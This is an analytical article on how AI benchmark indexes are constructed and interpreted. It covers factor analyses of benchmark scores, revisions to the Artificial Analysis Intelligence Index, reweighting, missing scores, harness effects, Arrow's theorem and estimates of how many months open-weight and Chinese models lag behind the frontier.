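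Subtracting the effect of size from the scores made less difference. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell by about a fifth. Much of what the tasks had in common was therefore unrelated to the number of parameters. It is also debatable whether the link with size counts against general ability being real. A child's vocabulary is real even though age explains much of its growth. Size may similarly be one of the causes of general ability, since developers build larger models because they tend to do better.

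If the general factor comes mostly from comparing weak systems with strong ones, it should shrink when the systems are of similar strength. Krakauer found such a pattern on four older benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 80% among seven models from the next six months. It accounted for 64% among four models from after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering.

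Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to support a firm conclusion. The fall could also have occurred because the later models were close to full marks on some of these tests, where differences between scores are largely due to chance. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component stayed above 90%. One dimension can therefore separate a 2023 model from a 2025 model very well and still be a poor guide to which of two new models is better.

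### Why studies find one, three, five or eight factors

A table of real scores never fits one factor perfectly, so researchers need a rule for how many factors to keep. *Kaiser's rule* keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark has. Another common rule keeps adding factors until they account for a set share of the variance, such as 85%.

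*Parallel analysis* compares the eigenvalues of the real table with those of random tables. A computer generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of the random ones in the same position. Random numbers correlate somewhat by chance, especially when there are few rows, so this rule is stricter for small samples.

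| Study | Systems and tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
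| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The oldest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors, which it named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A model's size was more strongly linked to comprehension than to the other two. The sample of 29 models was very small for this kind of analysis.

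Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors, including comprehension of long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They point out that two models with Arena ratings of 1322 and 1316, which most readers would treat as a tie, had quite different strengths on these factors. They chose eight to balance statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is the one correct number.

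Different rules for choosing the number of factors give different answers on Zhu's data. The first eigenvalue is 9.53 and the second is 0.91. Parallel analysis keeps one factor, because the second eigenvalue is below 1.57, the 95th percentile for second eigenvalues in random tables of the same size. Kaiser's rule also keeps one. An 85% threshold would keep two, since the first two components together account for 87% of the variance. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters, favours four.

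But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because parallel analysis gave one, three and five factors on different tables. The number of factors also depends on which tests and systems are in the table. Forty-four tasks that range from summarising news to answering medical questions can reveal more separate abilities than ten popular measures of "intelligence" can. A study that finds one factor therefore hasn't shown that AI systems have only one ability.

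### One factor, but better predictions from three

Zhu ran two tests on the same data and got opposite answers. The data were a copy of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (each one model at one effort setting). For the main results, Zhu used only the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark.

Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, and τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench test whether a model can follow a company's rules while using its software. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything a general index misses.

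Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. By the criteria Zhu set before the analysis, they don't. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, even after an adjustment for release date. Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploratory step, and the four economic benchmarks loaded on one of them, at 0.50 to 1.01. But "economic" is a doubtful name for that factor, because other kinds of benchmarks also loaded on it. A harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, loaded at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalizes invented answers, loaded at 0.69.

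In the second test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark from the table and used the other eleven to predict its scores, once from their plain average and once from three factors. To keep the test fair, Zhu estimated the factors from four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the scores of the remaining fifth, repeating this until every configuration had a predicted score.

Three factors predicted the missing scores better than the single index did, accounting for 81% of the variation against 77%. Zhu's main measure, ΔMSE, is the mean squared error of the single-index predictions minus that of the three-factor predictions. It was 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where guessing the average score for every model gives an error of about 1. The gain was positive for all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

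These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts a score with a weighted sum. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. With these methods, the single index predicted scores more accurately. ΔMSE was −0.23 for one and −0.18 for the other, several times the size of the gain under ridge regression. Zhu attributes this to the small sample of 96 configurations, saying the tree methods were already less accurate with one input and became even less accurate with three. That is plausible, since a tree can only approximate a straight line with steps. But Zhu did not fix the prediction method in advance, so the evidence for several dimensions is weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

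Both results can hold because a small second dimension can improve predictions without being large enough to count as a factor. The first component leaves only 2.47 of the 12 units of variance for the other eleven. The second component has 0.91 of these, about four times the average of 0.22, but parallel analysis rejects it because its eigenvalue is below the threshold of 1.57. Zhu adds that the sample is small for the structural test. More data would probably not change the verdict if the eigenvalue stayed at 0.91, because the eigenvalues of a random table average exactly 1 and the second-largest of twelve will be above that however many rows there are.

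Three factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better than an average did, so the extra information isn't limited to paid work. Zhu kept the other economic benchmarks in the table when predicting each one, so the study doesn't show how well academic tests alone could predict economic ones.

Zhu's prediction errors suggest that two configurations with the same average on eleven benchmarks will typically differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on the twelfth. Matching them on three factors reduces the difference only to about 0.6 standard deviations. Most of the variation in a test's scores that a single index fails to predict is therefore noise or specific to that test, and replacing the one number with three would recover little of it.

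### The "Claudiness" dimension

Epoch AI's data cover a wider variety of tasks, including some that involve video, computer games and ordinary desktop software. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component accounted for about half of the variance. The benchmarks Burnham lists all had positive weights of similar size on this component, so it looks like general capability.

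Half is much less than the 86% of variation that Ho and colleagues' formula explains in similar data. But the 86% includes variation that arises because some benchmarks are harder than others, which can be explained without any theory of capability. A principal component analysis first removes these differences in difficulty, leaving only the differences between models on the same test. Burnham also had to fill many gaps in the table with estimates based on similar models, so the exact share is uncertain.

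The second component was much smaller, and its significance was borderline under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham first described it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" (agentic tasks require a model to act over many steps). A colleague said that it was Claude. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

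A borderline component would normally deserve little attention, but this one is more credible because it cleanly separates two developers' models, even though the analysis contained no information about who made each model. It also matches Anthropic's reputation for focusing on agentic coding.

### Deep or contingent?

A strong first component could arise in two ways, which Burnham calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, and doing so improves their models at everything. In the contingent world, many independent abilities each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on every ability.

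Psychologists have had a similar dispute about *g*. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that correlations between tests also arise if the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical *g*, a pattern in the scores, from *g* as the cause of that pattern. Factor analysis can establish that the pattern exists, but not that *g* causes it.

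The difference matters most to users of a ranking when no benchmark covers their task. In the deep world, the top model on an index will probably also be good at an unusual task, such as cataloguing a museum's collection, whereas in the contingent world it will be good at that task only if a developer has paid for improvement on similar tasks. Burnham also concludes that in a contingent world capabilities can keep rising broadly, but only while developers can afford each improvement.

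Past AI systems include examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Burnham treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which gains in one skill need not carry over to others, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

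That weakness did not last. By July 2026, some models from both OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. This fits either explanation, since Anthropic may have invested in mathematics specifically, or a general improvement may have raised its models' mathematical ability too.

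Developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including simulated workplaces where models practise the tasks of one industry. This suggests that they don't expect general improvement to be enough. But such practice could also improve performance on unrelated tasks, in which case the spending would be compatible with a single underlying ability.

Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that they can't have practised, to see whether the results follow the general component. A close match would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

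A training experiment would be more direct. A developer could take two copies of a model, give one extra practice in a single field such as accounting software, and then test both on mathematics, vision and writing. Broad gains would suggest a deep ability, while gains only in accounting would suggest a contingent one. Kearns also concedes that an observational study of leaderboard scores can't establish what causes them, and suggests intervening on the internal parts of a model linked to particular capabilities.

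### What happens when people are on the scale

In 2026, a group outside Epoch rebuilt ECI to include nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts. To fit people and AI models on a single axis, the group had to leave out eight benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI, that are easy for people and hard for many AI models. Leaving them out favours the AI models, because people have less of an advantage on the remaining tests.

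The group then kept all the benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a's measure how much the benchmark depends on each. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and c is the score that guessing would give, such as 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

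Two abilities can produce rankings that a single ability cannot. Suppose a puzzle test draws only on the first ability and a science test only on the second, each with a weight of 2 and a difficulty of 0, and guessing scores nothing. A person with abilities of 1 and −1 would score 88% on the puzzles and 12% on the science test, while an AI model with abilities of −1 and 1 would score 12% and 88%. The person would rank first on the puzzles, and the AI model would rank first on the science test.

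The group named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In this model, whether AI has overtaken people depends on the axis. At the end of August 2026, the leading models were above all the human levels on the science axis, about level with a skilled generalist on the agentic axis, and probably above the average person but below experts on fluid intelligence.

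The four-axis version predicted scores that the group had held back much better than a one-axis version did. But the number four is tentative, because only 6% of the table had scores in it, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes unless the group added assumptions. It had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

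The axis for older tests may not reflect a separate ability. Developers have mostly stopped running the tests that define it, so leading models have no results on them. The human lead on this axis is over systems from 2024 and earlier.

### An uneven model: Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much one model's standing can vary between tests. It took first place on Code Arena: Frontend, where people vote on the code that models write for the visible part of websites and apps. The Decoder gives its rating as 1679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1631) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1618). But Kimi K3 scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where the best American models came close to 90%.

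The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for this purpose, scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

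A defender of a single scale could reasonably reply that votes on web pages measure taste as well as skill. If Code Arena uses the usual rating formula, Kimi K3's 48-point lead also means voters would prefer it to Fable 5 only about 57% of the time. In all the other results, Kimi K3 is behind the American leaders. A company that wants attractive web pages may still care more about the votes than about the mathematics.

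The distance to the leading models also varies between tests, even within hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 was therefore about a third of the way from GLM-5.2 to the leaders, but only 15% of the way on ExploitBench. The agencies describe their results as preliminary. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability.

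Averages hide a sharper difference in the most serious result in ExploitBench, running arbitrary code on the target. The leading American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although that network had no active defenders.

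## How far does the order depend on how the index is built?

Kimi K3 came first when people voted on web pages and trailed badly on hard mathematics, so how good it looks in an index depends largely on which tests the builder picks. The builder also decides how much each test counts, what software and budget the models get, whether the questions are public, and how to handle missing scores. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index three times between early September and late October 2026, so the same models have scores on four versions.

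### Two models on four versions

On 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the index with 66 points, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out two days later and scored 61.

| Version | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 66 | 61 | |
| 4.2 (4 September) | 57 | 55 | Adds long office projects and questions on long PDFs, drops a saturated science test |
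| 4.3 (September) | 53 | 53 | Harder command-line tasks, and business-software tasks in place of a banking test |
| 5 (27 October) | 49 | 57 | New coding and science tests, harder versions of others |

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts Fable 5.1 ten points below Gemini 4 Carbon's 59 on version 5. In eight weeks, Fable 5.1 went from leading Astra by five points to trailing it by eight, although nothing suggests that either model had changed.

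Small revisions to the index can affect the order. Version 4.3 replaced tests that made up only 15% of the index, and Fable 5.1's remaining two-point lead disappeared. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra was ahead on both new tests, and that Fable 5.1 was stronger on the office projects and on SciCode, a scientific programming test. Version 5 dropped SciCode and added Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra came first.

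Ties can also break between versions of the index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Astra at 53 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but was seven points behind on version 5.

When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several big launches, but had decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5. It wanted harder tasks that were closer to real work, and more private test material so that developers couldn't game the results. The private share of the index doubled to 40% with that version, then rose to 45% and later to 60%.

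These are good reasons, but the changes make scores from different versions impossible to compare. The same thing had happened in January, when the top score fell from 73 to 50 because version 4.0 replaced three older tests with new ones, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

The category weights changed as well. The "General" category counted for 25% of the index in January, 18% in June, 30% in September and 25% again in October, according to Artificial Analysis's version history. These changes probably mattered less than the new tests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists the category scores behind Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 on version 5: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The same scores would give 27.2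 with June's weights and 28.1 with September's. The comparison is rough because some tests moved between categories, but the total changes by only about two points, even for a model with such uneven scores.

Some changes to the index barely affect the order. In August the company replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, and the rankings stayed "largely consistent" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

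### Why the open-weight models fell back

Open-weight models fell much further behind the leader on version 5. The best of them had trailed by three points on version 4.3, but on version 5 the best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 12. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. GLM-5.3, one of the downloadable models, had scored at least 42 on version 4.3.

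Reports on the gap can therefore go out of date quickly. In a report published on 15 September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla's data stopped at 1 September and that the index had since moved to a different set of tests.

The Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* objects that version 5, with its many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, suits expensive American models. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from ITHome (IT之家), argues instead that private questions removed the inflation from scores that developers had optimised on public questions, and that the open models had not suddenly become worse.

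Readers can use the published results to check how much of the gap private questions could explain. The table compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5.5, which led the index when version 5 came out, on the four tests that the company had added or replaced with harder versions.

| Test | Questions | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
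| HLE-Diamond | public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | private | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These four tests account for about 11.5 of the 12 points. On the other half of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about level with Opus 5.5, and it ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work.

More than half of the gap comes from the two public tests, so private questions can't be the whole explanation. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers may have had little time to train for it. But HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a public test already in version 4.3. The simplest explanation for much of the gap is that Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker at science and expert knowledge, and that version 5 has more tests that show this.

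Harder tests also widen the gaps between models' scores. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but the index uses only 40 because Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 and Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solve the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so leaving those questions out widens the gap from six points to eleven.

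Private questions have a drawback too, because outsiders can't check them for errors or judge whether the questions resemble their own work. They are also not fully secret, since a company that tests a closed model normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

News reports disagree about which model leads version 5, mostly because they were written on different days. Opus 5.5 led with 58 on 27 October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model first with 59 a day later, and Fable 5.2 overtook it in November.

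### Reweighting a government comparison

CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 shows how much the domain weights would have to change to reverse the two models' order. The averages below use CAISI's published scores and weight the five domains equally, as CAISI does.

| Domain | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Software engineering | 69.5 | 59.0 |
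| Natural sciences | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| **Average** | **70.7** | **63.1** |

On science and mathematics alone, DeepSeek leads by 89.2 to 87.6. Suppose someone gives these two domains a combined weight w, split equally, and divides the rest equally among the other three. DeepSeek gains 1.6 points per unit of weight on the first group and loses 13.8 on the second, so the two models tie when

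1.6w = 13.8(1 − w)

which gives a w of about 0.9. DeepSeek comes out ahead only if science and mathematics make up more than about 90% of the index. Putting the extra weight on mathematics alone would take about 79%. A mathematics department might want such an index, but hardly anyone would call it a measure of general capability.

DeepSeek's 32% in cybersecurity is an estimate, but the actual score would have to be about 70% to close the gap in the equally weighted average, so the order doesn't depend on this estimate.

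Changing the weights can easily change the order of two models with similar totals and different strengths, such as Astra and Fable 5.1. Models with totals that are far apart usually keep their order, because the stronger one leads on most tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches or beats DeepSeek on all nine of CAISI's benchmarks, so no choice of weights can put DeepSeek ahead.

### What to do with an empty cell

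GPT-5.4 mini, which has no score for abstract reasoning, shows how much the treatment of missing scores can matter. DeepSeek does at least as well as GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks for which both have results, so it seems obvious that DeepSeek should rank higher.

If an index averages only the domains in which each model has a score, GPT-5.4 mini gets 65.3 over four domains and DeepSeek gets 63.1 over five. GPT-5.4 mini ranks higher because it has no score in the fifth domain, where DeepSeek scored only 46%. If the index counts the missing score as zero, GPT-5.4 mini falls to 52.2. If the builder fills in an estimate, the order depends on whether that estimate is above or below 54%.

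The fairest simple solution is to compare the two models only on the domains they share, where DeepSeek leads 67.3 to 65.3. This gets difficult with hundreds of models, because each pair may share different tests. The joint estimation that CAISI and Epoch AI use handles gaps better, but it assumes that one capability number predicts the missing score.

### Harness and effort

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, which is the software, tools and budget it gets during a test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is meant to treat every developer's model alike, and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

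Neither result is clearly the right one. The standard harness is better for comparing models, since a high score can't come from extra software that only one of them has. But customers may well use a model with its developer's software, in which case the higher score could better predict the performance they will get. A standard harness also isn't perfectly neutral, because it may resemble the software that one developer used in training more than another's.

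Smaller differences are common even on well-known benchmarks. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It attributes this to differences in instructions, software and budget.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting, at an average cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, at $0.98 per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, scored 36 at its highest setting, one point more than Opus 5.5 at its lowest.

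Many buyers therefore need a different comparison from a ranking at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Someone who can spend about a dollar per task would do much better with it than with Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 ranks higher.

The effect of a model's effort setting also depends on which tests the index uses. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap between its scores at the lowest and highest settings was 20 points on version 4.3 of the index and 29 on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap grew from 10 points to 20.

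### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be convenient if there were one correct way to combine several benchmarks. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that limits what any such method can do. In the version for benchmarks, each benchmark is a voter that ranks the models. Suppose there are at least three models and at least two benchmarks, and the method has to produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are. Three further conditions seem reasonable:

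- If every benchmark places A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two, and not on any third model.
- No single benchmark decides the overall order in every case.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all of them. Averaging the ranks, for example, breaks the second condition. Suppose A beats B on three of five benchmarks. With only these two models, A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Then a third model, C, is added. The three benchmarks that favour A give the order A, B, C, and the other two give B, C, A. The average rank is now 1.8 for A and 1.6 for B, so B leads, although the results for A and B have not changed.

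The theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the models on each benchmark. A weighted average also uses the distances between scores, and it meets all three conditions if the second is applied to the two models' scores instead of their ranks. That doesn't make the average objectively correct, and it works only if the builder can say how many points on one test are worth a point on another. If scores on different tests can't be compared in this way, the impossibility still holds, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970.

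The Intelligence Index uses such an exchange rate for AA-Briefcase, the test with long office projects, which produces an Elo-type rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a 100-point lead becomes five percentage points. The test has a weight of 15%, so that lead adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the effect without changing the official weight.

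Some researchers avoid Arrow's problem by assuming that a true order exists and that each result is noisy evidence of it. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, do this with individual questions as the voters. They tested three rules for turning the results into a ranking by comparing each ranking with the order by average score. On a leaderboard for models that process images and text, the agreement was 0.33 for Elo, 0.42 for the Bradley–Terry method and 0.64 for their own method, where 1 means an identical order. The choice of rule can therefore change the order a great deal even when the data stay the same. The comparison can't establish which rule is right, because average scores are, as the researchers admit, a poor yardstick.

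Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that rankings were less stable in more diverse benchmark collections, meaning those whose tasks rank the models more differently. They measured stability by how much a ranking changed after alterations that ought to be irrelevant, such as adding weak models to the list. The pattern held across seven collections that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks.

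If all the tests rank the systems in the same order, changing the weights can't alter that order, but one test would have been enough to produce it. If the tests disagree, the combined order depends on how much each one counts. Adding tests of new abilities is therefore likely to make the ranking more sensitive to the weights, and a very stable ranking may just mean that its tests all measure much the same thing.

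### The dispute over vote-based leaderboards

Arena's users supply both the questions and the verdicts, so the platform doesn't have to choose benchmarks or weights. It still has to decide which models take part and how often each one appears. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the platform, then called LMArena, made these decisions in ways that favoured a few large companies.

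The main complaint was that some developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also found that models from large companies appeared in more comparisons, which gave those companies more data about what voters ask and like.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said that any developer could test models before release, and that if one company chose to submit more versions, this didn't mean LMArena had treated the others unfairly. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public couldn't use.

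The reply is reasonable on access, but it doesn't remove the statistical problem. If a developer enters 27 equally good versions, the luckiest will on average score about two standard errors above its true rating. With a margin of eight points either way, which is at the upper end for Arena's list in late November 2026, luck would add about eight points, more than the gap between fifth and tenth place. Votes collected after the release would gradually remove this advantage if they replace or outnumber the earlier ones, but the developer would still benefit from having learned what voters like.

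### Missing margins of error

Many benchmarks give readers no way to judge whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models.

Artificial Analysis publishes the number of tasks, so the Intelligence Index's margin of error can be roughly calculated. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so a score of 59% has a standard error of up to six percentage points as an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks. On CritPt's 40 questions, the standard error is up to eight points. Combining the tests according to their weights, and leaving out AA-Briefcase, gives a 95% margin of up to three index points either way. The margin on the gap between two models may be smaller than their separate margins suggest, since they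 attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, but the 26-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 is too large to be.

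## What do rankings assume about progress?

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind compares the model with the American leaders of an earlier date. Such a claim goes beyond ranking two models on the same day, because it depends on how AI systems improve. Four assumptions matter most:

- Equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability, so a rise from 130 to 140 is as large as a rise from 150 to 160.
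- All developers travel the same path, so a follower with 150 points has about the same strengths and weaknesses as the leader had at 150.
- Abilities arrive in the same order. If the leader's models mastered competition mathematics before hacking, the follower's models will too.
- The follower will eventually reach the leader's present position.

A developer's models can gain capabilities in the usual order but at unusual intervals. For example, they might master mathematics as early as the leader's models did but take far longer to learn hacking.

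| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Model A is ahead of model B | None of the four, only suitable tests and weights |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | Equal steps |
| A can do what last August's leader could do | The same path |
| A can't yet do what leaders learned after August | The same order |
| A will match today's leader in eight months | That followers catch up, and at a known pace |

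Zhu found a single factor even after adjusting for release dates, which gives some support to the idea that AI systems progress along a common path. Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with that idea, because it came first in a vote on web pages but is weak at hard mathematics.

### Converting points into months

The simplest way to turn a gap in points into a lag is to divide it by the frontier's yearly rise:

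lag in months = 12 × gap ÷ yearly rise

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 15 points a year afterward. A 5-point gap is therefore about 7.5 months at the earlier pace and 4 months at the later one. A follower that stayed exactly 5 points behind the leader throughout would seem to have roughly halved its lag.

The pace also depends on which models the analyst includes. The frontier's rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 comes from reasoning models. For models that don't reason at length before answering, Epoch AI puts the rise at only 6 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gap equals 10 months of progress.

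The other method is to look up when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Suppose the best closed model has 150 points in January, and a successor with 158 arrives in May. An open model that comes out in May with 150 points is four months behind. With 151 points it would not be behind, because no closed model had 151 points before May. Dividing the point gap by 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months in the first case and six in the second. CAISI smooths out such jumps by fitting trend lines through frontier models' scores.

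The two methods can give very different results on real data. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 ECI points and four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months. Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Jumps in the frontier probably explain part of the difference.

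Looking up the date uses only the order of the scores, so stretching one part of the scale and compressing another wouldn't change the answer. Division also requires the scale to have equal steps and the scores to rise steadily.

Neither method predicts when a follower will catch up. If a follower is 8 points behind and both sides gain 14 points a year, it will reach the leader's present score in about seven months. If it gains only 10 while the leader still gains 14, it will need almost ten months. After a year the gap will have grown to 12 points, or about ten months at the leader's pace.

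Open-weight developers have kept up fairly well so far. Epoch AI's estimate of how far they are behind rose from 3 months and about 7 points to 4 months and 8 points. That increase is too small to show that they are losing ground, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive. For example, Epoch described the earlier 7-point gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are only about 3 points apart in a later edition of the index.

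### Why the published lags differ

| Estimate | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | about 2 months |
| CAISI | Five domains, including non-public tests | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models on ECI | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford | Public leaderboards | 2.7% |

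The first two estimates are for the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek considered it equal to American models that were about two months old at the time, while CAISI matched it with GPT-5, from August 2025.

Most of this disagreement comes from the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, in hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs. DeepSeek's report featured none of them, but they make up half of CAISI's weighted total. On the other half, DeepSeek V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6, which agrees with DeepSeek's account.

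That doesn't make two months the better estimate. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini also comes close to Opus 4.6 on most of the remaining benchmarks, so those benchmarks are poor at separating strong models from weaker ones. DeepSeek, unlike CAISI, could also choose which scores to publish after seeing them. But someone who cares little about hacking or abstract puzzles could reasonably estimate a lag shorter than eight months.

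Epoch's four-month lag is an average for a group of models. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a strong open-weight model from an American company would shorten Epoch's lag and leave CAISI's unchanged. The UK institute's range does not cover writing, science or mathematics.

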